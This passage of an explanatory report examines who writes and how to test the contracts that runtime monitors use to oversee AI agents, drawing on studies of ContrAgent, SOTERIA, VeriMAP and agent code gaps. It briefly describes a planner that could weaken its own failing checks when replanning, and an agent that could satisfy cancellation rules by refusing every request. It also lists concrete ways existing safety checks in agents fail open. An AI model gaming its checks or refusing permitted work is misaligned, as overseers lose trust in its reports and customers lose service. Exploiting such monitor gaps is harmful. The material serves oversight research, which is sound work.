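In the second case, most of the runs the monitor stops are legitimate. The monitor may still be worth using if each violation does serious harm and a stopped agent can easily recover. The results on GPT-5's recorded runs are more encouraging than this example, since ContrAgent flagged none of the safe ones.

Procedural lapses don't seem to decline steadily as models get larger. Without a guard, 82% of Opus 4.6's airline runs were free of violations, compared with 58% to 64% for the three smaller models that He and colleagues tested. But on the online-shop tasks, all four models scored between 86% and 90%, and on the file and terminal tasks, Opus did no better than Haiku, at 56%.

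## Who writes the contracts, and how good they are

Most of the violations ContrAgent missed probably broke rules that nobody had written into a contract, so a monitor's results depend heavily on who writes its contracts. At an airline, at least five authors could do it:

| Author | What the author knows | What may distort the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of a tool or of the agent's software | What the code needs in order to run | The developer wants the agent to keep running, so may let a failed check pass |
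| The policy owner, such as a refunds manager | The rules, the reasons for them and the exceptions | The airline loses money from overpayments, but not directly from wrongful refusals |
| The model that plans the task | The customer's request and the purpose of each step | The model's own plan has to pass the conditions |
| A separate model that turns policy text into formal rules | The text and the descriptions of the tools | The model has to guess where the text is unclear |
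| A program that infers rules from traces | What happened in past runs | The rules repeat the habits and mistakes of whoever produced the traces |

When several people could write a check, each can assume that another has written it. In *Fourteen Years of Software Engineering at ETH Zurich* (2017), Meyer describes a course in which student teams from different universities built parts of the same program. Some teams wrote date modules that accepted 31 September because they thought callers should check their dates. Teams that called those modules assumed that any date they received was valid. Meyer had only encouraged the students to use contracts, and in later years he required them.

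### What developers write

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 496 *call sites* in 40 popular open-source agents. A call site is a place where the agent's software sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply.

In these contracts, the model is the routine and the software around it is the caller. If the model replies that the agent should cancel reservation A, a check on that reply is a postcondition of the call to the model. It is also a precondition of the cancellation, because it runs first. The study's postconditions therefore include many of the checks that would count as preconditions in this airline plan.

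At 82% of the sites, the software checked something both before and after calling the model. But only 26 of the 492 sites (5.3%) met every condition that Weng and colleagues judged necessary, and the median site met a third of them. The sites did not fully meet 72% of the postconditions, 62% of the preconditions and 47% of the conditions on how the software words its request.

The 5.3% figure understates how well the software does, because a single gap is enough for a site to fail. Across all sites, the software fully met 37% of the necessary conditions. The median job needed four conditions, and if each had an independent 37% chance of being met, only about 2% of such jobs would meet all four. Most gaps were partial. The software enforced 39% of the necessary conditions for some values or paths but not others, and it enforced nothing for 15%.

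The checks mostly concern the form of a reply rather than its meaning. Weng and colleagues counted 557 pieces of code that extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that test whether a value is on an allowed list or within a range. This fits developers' incentives, since a reply that crashes the program is obvious the first time it happens, while a well-formed reply that proposes the wrong action can go unnoticed.

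Four of the gaps show how a check can exist and still fail:

| Agent | What the check is for | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| STORM, which writes encyclopedia-style articles | Rejecting unsuitable topics | Approves the topic unless the model's reply starts with "No", so a reply of "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval |
| Gemini CLI, a coding agent | Asking a model whether a tool call complies with a security policy (an optional feature) | Allows the call if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails |
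| Skyvern, which operates web browsers | Blocking clicks that a policy forbids | Works out that the click is forbidden, then never reads that result |
| JARVIS, which hands tasks to other models | Using only the tools on offer | Runs a tool that the model named even when the list of candidates was empty |

Developers also rely on the prompt to enforce many conditions that code could easily check. Weng and colleagues found 268 of these in 27 agents. In TradingAgents, a financial agent, the prompt calls for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

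Ordinary software has a similar pattern. *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications* (Schiller, Donohue and colleagues, 2014) analysed nearly 44,000 contract clauses in 90 projects. About three-quarters only checked that data was present, and 18% of the postconditions repeated what the code already said. Two of the teams studied closely wrote their contracts after the code, which makes it easy to describe what the code does instead of what it should do.

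The same researchers showed two developers further contracts that a program had inferred from runs of their software. The developers accepted suggestions that fit how they already used contracts, but didn't take up new uses. One who had never written an object invariant accepted none of the suggested ones. Better tools may therefore give developers more conditions of the kinds they already write without changing which kinds they think of.

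#### How many of the gaps matter

Most of the gaps in the agents' contracts would do no serious harm. Weng and colleagues traced all 1,697 gaps through the code and ruled out 1,407, for example because another check would stop the bad value or because nothing used it. The other 290 were on outputs that could cause harm. Enforcing the missing condition would prevent or limit the harm in 114 of those cases, or 7% of all the gaps.

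These 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults. Weng and colleagues triggered the bad behaviour in 38 of the faults, nearly always using a real model. Patches of 1 to 366 lines stopped the original attack or error in all 38 cases, but closed every related route in only 23. Some of the other 15 needed a judgement about meaning that a simple check can't make.

The 7% is a security figure, and an overseer checking whether an agent kept to its plan would probably count more gaps as important. The study excluded any gap whose only effect was a failed run or a worse result. That would exclude a gap that led an agent to give a customer the wrong departure time, even though the customer could miss the flight.

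The faults also don't all require an attacker. The researchers classified 22 of the 60 as faults that could arise from an ordinary error by the model. When a fault didn't cause bad behaviour in the tests, it was usually because the model refused to produce the harmful value or its provider's safety filter blocked it, not because the agent's software stopped it. A developer who switched to another model could lose that protection without changing any code.

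### Deriving a contract without seeing the code

Reading an agent's code shows which checks it contains, but not which ones are missing. Suppose an airline's code checks the 24-hour limit before cancelling a booking but doesn't check whether any flight has already been flown. Someone who writes a contract from that code is likely to include the 24-hour limit and leave out the check for flown flights.

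Weng and colleagues therefore had a model derive each expected contract without access to the code. They divided the work between four agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which couldn't see one another's working:

1. A *specification agent* reads the code and describes the job in general terms, including its inputs, its result, what the software does with the result and how far the result may legitimately vary. The description has to remain true if a developer replaces the current prompt and checks.
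2. A *derivation agent* receives only that description. It lists the ways the job could go wrong and proposes conditions to prevent them.
3. An *extraction agent* reads the code and lists the conditions that it enforces, without seeing the expected contract.
4. A *comparison agent* compares the two lists and looks for gaps.

The derivation agent may include a condition only if the agent can describe a concrete failure that would occur without it, the condition rejects no legitimate result, and the other conditions don't already imply it. Without these limits, a model could make every program look bad by proposing dozens of desirable checks. Two of the paper's authors then reviewed every expected condition, also without seeing the code, and a third settled their disagreements.

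The separation isn't complete, because the specification agent has read the code and could pass on the code's omissions. The reviewers flagged 48 descriptions for depending on how the code worked, though they often disagreed about which. Excluding the flagged cases changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point. The derivation agent wasn't just copying, since 15% of the expected conditions had no counterpart in the code.

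A more serious limit for an airline is that the description contains only what someone can learn from the software. If the rule about flown flights appears in a policy manual but not in the agent's code or prompts, the derivation agent can't find it. The method is better at finding general precautions, such as rejecting a tool that wasn't available, than the rules of a particular business.

All four agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so a type of failure that the model tends to overlook could be missing from every expected contract unless a reviewer noticed. Any such omission would make the software look better than it is. On the other hand, Weng and colleagues acknowledge that analysts could reasonably disagree about whether some of the conditions are necessary.

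### Turning a written policy into rules

A policy owner knows the rules that the code leaves out, but usually can't write them in a form that a monitor can test. In SOTERIA, a language model drafts the rules, and people inspect them and write any missing ones by hand. They also go through the policy clause by clause to check that every rule about changing data has at least one formula, if a monitor could test that rule on the trace.

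He and his colleagues report that this took a few hours for each of their three benchmarks, most of it spent reading the policy and checking the model's output. They ended up with 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for the online shop and 41 for the file and terminal tasks. Each list is short enough for one person to read in full, and the airline could reuse its list for every customer.

A real company would probably need more than a few hours. The people checking these formulas had designed the system and knew its notation. A refunds manager would have to work with someone who could read formulas, and the company's rules might be spread over several manuals that aren't quite consistent.

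The checking also missed errors, which He and colleagues corrected only while auditing their results. They don't report how many. The clause-by-clause check only confirms that each rule has a formula, so it can easily pass a formula that misstates the rule. For example, the rule described earlier let any insured customer cancel, although the plan required a health or weather reason. An airline that started with the first version of the rules might have discovered such errors only after its agent had acted on them.

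The cancellation rules also restrict only when the agent may cancel a booking, so an agent that refused every cancellation would satisfy all of them. In the experiments, the benchmarks' own scoring penalised wrongful refusals. An airline would need a separate rule against them, and it has less financial reason to write one than its customers would have.

#### Using a separate model to formalise the policy

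He and colleagues hope to reduce the manual work with methods such as the one in *A neurosymbolic approach to natural language formalization and verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues (2026). *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI for finance, describes similar work by Bayless and colleagues, in which a language model translates a written policy into a standard notation for automated theorem provers. Each rule is written in both formal notation and ordinary language. Amazon offers this kind of translation to customers in its Bedrock service.

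The ordinary-language version lets a refunds manager review the rules without learning the notation, but the monitor enforces the formal version. If the same model wrote both, the manager could approve "within 24 hours of booking" while the formula measured 24 hours from departure.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds two kinds of check to the translation. One model writes the rules in Cedar, a language for specifying who may do what. An ordinary program then rejects rules that have syntax errors, don't match the tools' definitions, contradict one another or have no effect. A second model judges whether the rules match the original text. The program can't detect that a rule has 48 hours where the airline's policy has 24, so the airline depends on the second model to catch that error.

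*NeuroSTAR* (2026) has several models translate the same sentence into temporal logic. A program compares the formulas as automata and uses the differences to guide the models towards a single answer. On the two most strictly filtered sets of test sentences, the method translated 96.4% and 100% of the sentences correctly.

To get usable tests, though, the researchers had to remove the 48% of sentences in existing benchmarks that were ambiguous or inconsistent. A company can't discard half of its policy. Using several models helps catch one model's random errors, but they may all misread an unclear sentence in the same way, so someone with authority over the policy has to decide what the sentence means.

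When the researchers applied the method to driving law, the main obstacle was that the law referred to things the formal language had no term for. An airline would have the same trouble with a rule about "family emergencies", since no tool call records whether an emergency is real. A better translator wouldn't help, because the monitor would still have no record to check.

People still need to review the contracts. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks tool calls with the theorem prover Lean, starts from a reviewed policy. The proof can establish that a call complies with the formal rules, but not that those rules match what the airline meant.

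### Inferring rules from traces

A program can also infer contracts from records of what tools did. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) gave language models different kinds of evidence about 100 invented tools and asked them to write each tool's preconditions and effects. A score of 1 in the table means a model listed exactly the right facts. Omissions and extra facts both lower the score.

| Evidence | Preconditions | Effects | Whole contract exactly right |
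|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's name (average of several models) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Name, description, input and output formats, and documentation (average of several models) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 51% |
| All of these plus traces (Claude Opus 4.8 only) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 77% |

Giving the models documentation made their preconditions perfect but their descriptions of effects slightly worse. For example, the documentation described the calendar search tool as returning a list of events, so several models gave that as its effect. But the next tool in the task needed the identifier of one particular event. Traces record the state before and after each call, so they showed this identifier appearing.

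Babu and Iyer then used the contracts in their earlier program, which shows an agent only the next tool on the shortest path to its goal. They followed the correct solution to each task and tested whether the program showed the right tool at each of 283 steps. With contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from documentation, the program showed the right tool at 84.1% of steps and no tool at 7.8%. With contracts that Opus 4.8 wrote from traces, it showed the right tool at every step.

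Four models also attempted 102 tasks. They completed 98% of them with contracts that Opus 4.8 had inferred from documentation and traces, and 99% with contracts written by hand. The inferred contracts didn't have to be exactly right, as long as they preserved the links between one tool's effects and the next tool's preconditions.

#### Why these results flatter the method

The traces came mainly from correct solutions to the benchmark's tasks, and the 283 steps in the test also followed correct solutions. If a search in the traces returned an event identifier that the correct solution used next, the inferred contract contained exactly the link that the test required. Babu and Iyer don't describe holding back any tasks to test the contracts on sequences that the traces hadn't covered. The contracts that ContrAgent learned from recorded attacks had a similar weakness.

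The invented tools also made the job easier. Their responses were simulated, so the traces had no timeouts, stale data or unexpected side effects. The models received a fixed list of the facts a contract could include, but a real company would have to work out that list first. The list also affects how bad the documentation looks. "Returns a list of events" is a reasonable description of a search tool, but it counted as wrong partly because the benchmark's designers had chosen a more specific term.

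A larger problem for an airline is that successful traces contain little evidence about preconditions. To learn that a condition is necessary, a program needs examples of what happens when it's false. If every recorded cancellation involved an unflown trip, the traces are equally consistent with a rule against cancelling flown trips and with no such rule. And if every customer in the records was travelling alone, a program might infer that the agent can cancel only single-passenger bookings, and then block a family's cancellation.

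Babu and Iyer note that records of failed calls would help with some tools. But the airline's cancellation tool doesn't check eligibility, so its traces would show that flown trips can be cancelled. They wouldn't show whether the airline's rules allow the agent to request those cancellations.

Inferred contracts are also unreliable about which actions are dangerous. With documentation, the models labelled a tool's risk correctly only 67% of the time on average. An airline that used those labels to decide which tool calls need the strictest checks would often choose wrongly. Babu and Iyer recommend that people review contracts for high-risk actions such as sending, deleting or sharing.

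#### What older software shows

*A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts* (Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer, 2009) compared the two kinds of contract in ordinary programs. The researchers took 25 classes (units of code) that already had contracts written by their programmers, from sources that included standard libraries and students' work. They then used Daikon, a tool that runs a program many times and reports conditions that held in every run.

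Daikon produced about five times as many relevant clauses as the programmers had written, but found only about 60% of the programmers' own clauses. About a third of its output was wrong or irrelevant, and someone had to discard it.

Meyer (2009) concluded in *Contracts written by people, contracts written by machines* that people and machines are good at different things. The extra clauses weren't necessarily the most useful, however. According to *Inferring Better Contracts* (Wei, Furia and colleagues, 2011), inference tools tend to find simple conditions, the kind programmers already write easily.

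Weng and colleagues found that developers mostly check the form of a reply. A tool like Daikon, applied to agents, would probably add many more checks of that kind, and the conditions it missed might include the ones that express what the program is for. The Daikon study is old, though, and a language model that reads documentation as well as traces may find conditions that Daikon couldn't. The Contract2Tool results suggest this, but only for invented tools.

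A contract inferred from a program's behaviour also describes its bugs. If the airline's agent has always refunded the fare without the taxes, a tool that infers rules from its traces may produce a rule that refunds must exclude taxes. The monitor would then block correct refunds.

### When the planner writes its own checks

Among the contract writers, only the planning model has information about why each step is in the plan. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriMAP, a system that uses this information. The planner, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, divides a task into subtasks and writes checks for the result of each. Some checks are short programs, and others are instructions for a language model acting as judge. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, carries out the subtasks without being shown the overall task.

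A result must pass every check. If it fails, the cheaper model gets the reasons and tries again, up to three attempts by default. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan and execution restarts from the beginning. The system allows up to five rounds.

One VeriMAP example shows what the planner's knowledge adds. The task was to decide whether there is a number x that never solves a certain equation, whatever the value of another number, *a*. The cheaper model solved the equation for *a* and got a fraction whose denominator is zero when x is 2 or −2, so it concluded that neither number could ever be a solution. But at −2 the numerator is also zero, and −2 solves the equation for every value of *a*. A general-purpose judge that saw only that step accepted the answer. VeriMAP's planner had included a later step with access to the original equation and a check written in code, which caught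 the mistake.

In VeriMAP, checks written by the planner did better than a general-purpose judge in all five main tests. VeriMAP solved 41% of hard programming tasks, compared with 28% for the version with the judge. On mathematics competition problems, VeriMAP solved 41.2% and the version with the judge solved 29%. But GPT-4.1, the model used as the planner, solved 40.8% of those problems when working alone with the same tools, so the checks did little more there than bring a cheaper model up to the planner's level.

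The kind of check matters too. For questions about news articles, the planner wrote almost all its checks in ordinary language. On those questions, VeriMAP did 10 points worse than the general-purpose judge with o3 as the planner, and 14 points worse with Claude Sonnet 4. These models may have planned badly for that task, but the result gives no reason to trust a planner's checks when a program can't run them.

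#### What passing the checks is worth

Xu and colleagues also report how often VeriMAP's checks gave the wrong verdict, apparently as shares of all tasks. On the hard programming tasks, for example, the general-purpose judge's rate of false passes was 71.62%, exactly the share of tasks that its version of the system got wrong, so it passed every wrong solution.

| VeriMAP's tasks | Solved | Wrong but passed the checks | Right but failed the checks |
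|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Competition mathematics | 41.2% | 55.4% | 1.0% |
| Hard programming | 40.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |

On the competition problems, about 94% of VeriMAP's wrong answers had passed all the checks. This is partly because the system retries until something passes, so the remaining errors are mostly ones the checks can't detect. But these are still the errors an overseer faces. Only about 42% of the competition answers that passed were right. On the hard programming tasks, about 45% of the solutions that passed were right, and the checks also rejected more than half of the correct solutions.

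GPT-4.1 is well behind the strongest models of late 2026, which would presumably write better checks. But any planner will likely struggle most to write good checks for the tasks it finds hardest to plan.

### Keeping the author separate from the agent

A model that plans the work and also decides what counts as success has a conflict of interest, which matters even if the model is honest. If it misreads a customer's message and plans to cancel the wrong reservation, it will also write its conditions about that reservation, and the mistaken cancellation will satisfy them all.

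Replanning can make the conflict worse. When a result keeps failing in VeriMAP, the same planner reads a record of what failed, then writes a new plan and new checks. The procedure doesn't require the new checks to be as strict as the old ones. Dropping the check that kept failing is an easy way to make a plan pass, and training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could encourage this.

In VeriMAP, the planner writes the checks and a cheaper model, the *executor*, carries out the steps. The executor can't change the checks, so they can catch its mistakes, though they're much less likely to catch the planner's. This may be acceptable to an overseer who has read and approved the plan, since the main remaining question is whether the executor kept to it. But the overseer then has to review the checks along with the plan, because a lax check leaves the executor free to depart from even a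 sensible plan.

In SOTERIA, the same model plans the task and carries it out, but the policy rules come from a written policy, and people settle them before the customer gets in touch. If the planner can't satisfy a rule, it may change the plan but not the rule. Xiao and colleagues likewise maintain ContrAgent's contracts separately from the agent's model, so the airline can replace the model without changing the rules.

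Using a different model isn't enough, because two models can share the same misunderstanding, especially if the second starts from the first one's plan. What the contract's author reads may matter more, which is the idea behind the blind method of Weng and colleagues. Their four agents ran on the same model, but the derivation agent found conditions missing from the code, because it hadn't seen the code.

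Under complete separation, the contract's author knows nothing about the plan and so can't say what its later steps need. Regression can supply some of those conditions if the tools' descriptions are accurate, but it can't supply one such as "choose flights with enough seats for this family". SOTERIA's planner can add conditions of that kind, while the policy rules stay fixed.

If a call has to satisfy both the policy's conditions and the planner's, the planner's conditions can block more calls but can't permit one that the policy forbids. A lax condition from the planner therefore leaves the agent no freer than the policy alone would. If the planner's condition is too strict, it wrongly blocks a call, and the planner can then relax it, preferably after the overseer has seen the change.

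The two sets together still don't protect a customer whose request the planner has misread, because the policy rules don't specify which reservation this customer meant. An airline could apply the blind method here too, by having a second model read the customer's messages but not the plan, and write down which reservation the agent may change. If the plan was to change a different one, the monitor could stop the run and have the agent ask the customer.

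## Testing and reviewing a contract before relying on it

A monitor will enforce a contract even if it contains mistakes, so an airline should look for them before its agent starts work. It can test the contract on runs whose correct verdict is already known, and use a program to check the conditions for logical faults. Someone also has to approve the contract, and their approval is only useful if they understand what it says.

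### Good runs and planted faults

A test needs two sets of traces. One contains legitimate runs, including unusual ones, and each run the contract rejects is a wrongful block. The other contains runs with deliberate mistakes, and each run the contract accepts is a missed violation.

Programmers call the second half of this *mutation testing*. In *MutDafny*, Amaral (2025) used it on contracts written for the Dafny verifier. Amaral made 40 kinds of small change to programs and recorded which changes the contracts failed to detect, then examined some of the undetected changes by hand and found five contracts that were too weak.

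The airline needs the good runs as well, since a contract that blocks every call would catch every fault.

This example tests three contracts for the airline plan, using invented figures. The loose contract requires only that the agent look up a reservation before cancelling it, and cancel it before refunding it. The middle contract has the plan's step contracts and invariant, but accepts the flown status from only one named tool. The tight contract also requires the agent to make exactly the five planned calls in the planned order.

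| Invented test runs | Number | Rejected by loose | Rejected by middling | Rejected by tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: follows the plan as written | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid: swaps the two checks | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Valid: repeats a lookup or a check | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Valid: also looks up another trip for the customer | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Valid: finds the flown status flight by flight | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
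| **All valid runs** | **20** | **0** | **2** | **15** |
| Fault: cancels without a lookup, refunds before cancelling, or checks A and cancels B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fault: skips the flown check, ignores its answer, cancels after 26 hours, refunds the wrong amount, or refunds twice | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fault: changes the customer's email address | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fault: tells the customer the wrong refund amount | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
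| **All faults** | **10** | **3** | **8** | **9** |

The loose contract misses 70% of violations and wrongly blocks no valid runs. The middling one misses 20% and wrongly blocks 10%, and the tight one misses 10% and wrongly blocks 75%. The tight contract catches one more violation than the middling one but rejects 13 more valid runs. It catches the changed email address only because it rejects every unplanned call, including harmless lookups.

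The individual runs are more useful than the totals because they show what to repair. If the middling contract accepted the flown status from any reliable source, it would reject none of the valid runs. If it had a frame condition protecting the customer's account details, it would miss only the misstatement, which conditions on tool calls don't cover.

The airline would then need new runs, since it revised the contract to fit these ones. It would also need more of them, because a contract that rejects none of 20 representative valid runs could still wrongly block up to about 14% of valid runs overall.

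Scoring preconditions and postconditions separately helps. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a model-written contract for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters alone. The precondition wrongly ruled out characters such as "+", while the postcondition allowed any result for most inputs. A verifier accepted the contract because the method satisfied it. The contract's author has to loosen the precondition and tighten the postcondition, which a single score can't show.

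### Choosing the faults

A planted fault is sometimes harmless. In the *Spec-Harness* example, 2 of the 33 altered versions of the method behaved exactly like the original, so no contract could have caught them. If the airline planted swapped checks as a "fault", it would penalise contracts for allowing a harmless change.

Faults planted on purpose also tend to be easier to catch than ordinary mistakes. In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) collected incorrect programs that a model wrote while trying to write correct ones, and added others that it wrote incorrectly on request. In one setup, the postconditions caught 44% of the ordinary mistakes but 55% of the whole collection. An airline should therefore take as many of its test faults as possible from real runs that went wrong.

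It also helps to test the contract with near misses, which are results that are only slightly wrong. In *SpecRL* (2026), a language model proposes plausible wrong results, such as values that are off by one or at a boundary. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes software that generates random results and small alterations of the right one, then looks for any that the specification accepts. For the airline, near misses could be a cancellation after 24.1 hours, a refund that is one cent too high, or a reservation number with two characters swapped.

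### Checks that need no test runs

A program can find some faults from the conditions alone. One is a *vacuous* condition, which is always true and so never blocks anything. For example, a postcondition might require that "the refund has gone out or the amount is still owed" when the airline's software defines "still owed" as "no refund has gone out". A solver can detect this by searching for a state that makes the condition false and finding none.

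A rule can also be vacuous in practice because its "if" part never comes true. A rule for bookings marked "Business Class" does nothing if the database records them as "business". A solver wouldn't flag this, because the formula itself is sensible. But if the rule never applies in thousands of recorded runs that include business-class bookings, something is wrong with it.

The opposite fault is a precondition that no state can meet. If someone copied "the reservation is active" into the refund's precondition, which already requires the reservation to be cancelled, the monitor would block every refund. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having Dafny try to prove a false statement from the contract's assumptions. Dafny can do so only if the assumptions contradict one another. If it can't, the precondition can probably be met, although Dafny may have failed to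 find the contradiction.

A precondition can also be possible to meet in general but not at its place in the plan. If the refund required *only* an active reservation, some states would meet that condition, but none would after step 4 cancels the reservation. SOTERIA's check of the whole plan would find this problem, and so would a single good run.

Contracts can also contradict each other. ContrAgent looks for this by asking whether any trace satisfies every assumption Aᵢ and every guarantee Gᵢ at once:

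(A₁ ∧ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ∧ G₂) ∧ … ∧ (Aₙ ∧ Gₙ)

If none does, Xiao and colleagues have the software find the smallest sets of contracts that can't all be satisfied. It ignores sets whose assumptions exclude each other, since those contracts never apply together. It also has to add basic arithmetic to the formula, because otherwise it treats "at most 5 calls" and "more than 7 calls" as unrelated and allows both to be true.

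Suppose one contract requires a confirmation email in every run, and another, which assumes the customer has opted out, forbids emails. The test reports a conflict. But if the first contract requires an email only after a refund, the test finds no conflict, because a run without refunds satisfies both contracts. The conflict appears only when a customer who has opted out is due a refund. To find such cases in advance, the author has to add the situation to the formula, for example by requiring that a refund occurs.

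### What stronger contracts catch

Most contracts are correct but incomplete. In *What Good Are Strong Specifications?*, Polikarpova, Furia and colleagues (2012) measured the benefit of completing them. They took 21 classes from a library that Eiffel programmers had used for more than 20 years and replaced the original postconditions and invariants with nearly complete ones, without changing the code. Then they tested both versions with millions of random calls.

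The original contracts revealed 48 real faults in the code, and the stronger ones revealed 103. The library's developers confirmed nearly all of these faults. One was in a routine that inserts one list into another. The original postcondition required only that the combined list have the right length and that the current position stay the same. Inserting "un" at the start of "fold" gave "funold", which has the right length, instead of "unfold". The stronger postcondition specified the whole sequence, so it caught the mistake.

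The improvement increased the contracts from 0.2 to 0.46 lines of specification per line of code. The tests also exposed 15 errors in the original contracts. They exposed none in the new contracts, but the researchers had already corrected the new contracts in trial runs. A list has an exact mathematical definition and a "family emergency" doesn't, so an airline shouldn't expect to get as close to a complete contract.

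*The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection* (Leveson, Cha and colleagues, 1990) reports an experiment that compared checks during a run with checks of its result. Twenty-four programmers wrote checks for an aerospace program, first from its requirements and then with the code in front of them. How well the checks worked varied greatly between programmers. Some potentially good checks were in the wrong place, and many checks reported errors that didn't exist.

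Even so, the checks exposed faults that had been missed when 28 versions of the program were compared on a million inputs. The comparison probably missed them because it covered only final results, while the checks could examine the program's internal state. This supports checking an agent's steps as well as its result, but also suggests that the benefit depends heavily on who writes the checks.

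### How strong model-written contracts are

In an early study of language models, Endres and colleagues asked GPT-4 and two weaker models to write postconditions from plain descriptions of 164 small Python functions. They counted a postcondition as correct if a reference solution satisfied it in every test, then measured the share of wrong programs it rejected.

When GPT-4 was prompted to capture the whole function, 63% of its postconditions were correct, and the correct ones caught 85% of the wrong programs on average. When it was prompted to capture just one aspect of the function, 77% were correct, but the correct ones caught only 52%. An author who wants a contract that rarely blocks correct behavior may therefore get one that misses many errors.

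The kind of condition also made a large difference. In a sample of 900 postconditions, nearly half tested the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number, and these tests caught 27% of the wrong programs. Only 17.5% included a test that part of the result equalled a particular expression, but such tests caught 89%. The airline's refund condition is of this stronger kind because it requires an exact amount.

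Newer models still often fail to write complete postconditions for real software. Zhang and Zhai (2026), in *POSTCONDBENCH*, tested five models on 420 methods from 121 open-source projects. They called a set of postconditions complete if it accepted the correct code and rejected every faulty version. There were about 27 faulty versions per method in Python and 22 in Java. GPT-5 wrote complete sets for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the models, fewer than half of the correct sets were complete.

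These percentages understate the contracts' strength, since a set that catches 26 of 27 faults counts as incomplete. The models are also about a year behind the strongest ones of late 2026. But the difference between correct and complete still matters to an overseer, because a contract that accepts every good run can easily look finished even when it misses faults.

Writing preconditions along with postconditions seems to help. In *Beyond Postconditions* (2025), 13% to 30% of the full contracts that models wrote were correct and strong enough for a program verifier to detect every planted fault, compared with 3% to 5% of the postconditions written on their own by an earlier method. This may be because a postcondition without a precondition has to hold even for inputs that the code was never meant to handle.

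People and models also overestimate how strong a specification is. Silva and colleagues call a specification *strong* if it allows exactly one result for each permitted input, and *weak* if it allows several for some input. To prove that a specification is weak, they look for a second program that satisfies it but gives a different result for the same input.

One example program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification, which a benchmark had labelled strong, required only that the answer not be negative. A program that always answers 0 satisfies it, even for a ladder that needs 462 more rungs.

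Silva and colleagues checked 3,910 methods from two benchmarks and found that about 85% had weak specifications. In one benchmark's single-method files, 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the other benchmark, people had assigned the labels and got 20 of 218 wrong. In 19 of those 20 cases, they had labelled a weak specification strong.

A specification can be weak in this sense and still be right for an agent. For example, a contract for choosing a suitable flight should allow several results. An overseer needs to know whether it allows any unacceptable ones, and a solver can't determine that unless someone specifies what is unacceptable.

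### Whether the approver can understand the contract

Research papers often describe formal rules as easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone but the authors. So they tested it on 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods.

Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of rules for one team's robots. They had to decide whether *every* plan that followed the rules would win and, if not, whether the rules allowed a losing plan or were impossible to follow. On average, they got 45% right. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 possible cases, so someone who approved everything would have scored about 50%.

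Participants were usually right about valid rules but usually wrong when the rules allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. An overseer could easily make the same mistake with an agent's contract by checking that it allows the approved plan without considering what else it allows.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better on average, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Practice may not fix this quickly. In a follow-up study, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), some participants learned actively, and some of those also received feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither group differed significantly from participants who had no active learning or feedback.

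The task was new to most participants, and mistakes cost them only a small part of their payment. A refunds manager, who knows the airline's rules and has more reason to be careful, might do better.

### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied what people get wrong. They gave students and researchers short formulas in the kind of temporal logic that ContrAgent uses, and asked them to translate in both directions:

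| Group | Wrong when translating a formula into English | Wrong when writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students in a later year | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing contracts was leaving out "always", which made a rule meant for the whole run apply at only one moment. An airline's rule that "a refund must match the recorded amount" would then cover only the first call.

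About half of the 57 students also missed that "until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually. The formula "no refund until a policy check" requires a check even if nobody asks for a refund. The refund rule given earlier therefore has a second part, which allows runs that contain no refund. Without that part, a run in which the customer only asks a question would violate the rule.

Some participants wrote formulas such as "(always red) until not red". If red is on at the start, no run can satisfy this, because red would have to stay on forever and also go off. A program that tested the formula together with that starting state would catch the mistake. It wouldn't catch a missing "always", because a formula without it still makes sense.

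Experience with the logic reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a second study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, surveyed 24 people, reached through a research symposium, about the version of the logic for runs that end, which ContrAgent uses. Respondents got 20% of the descriptions and 34% of the written formulas wrong.

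### Translating the contract back into plain language

One remedy is to have a program translate each finished formula back into ordinary language so that the approver can compare it with the policy. ContrAgent does this for human review. However, Xiao and colleagues' benchmarks test the finished contracts and don't measure whether reviewers notice errors in them.

The evidence that translation helps is mixed. In both studies by Greenman and colleagues, people made fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them, which supports having a model write them and a person review them. But when Siu and colleagues tested formulas, decision trees and English text set out line by line, participants preferred the English but were no more accurate with it. Their main difficulty was probably working out everything the rules allowed, and English doesn't make that easier.

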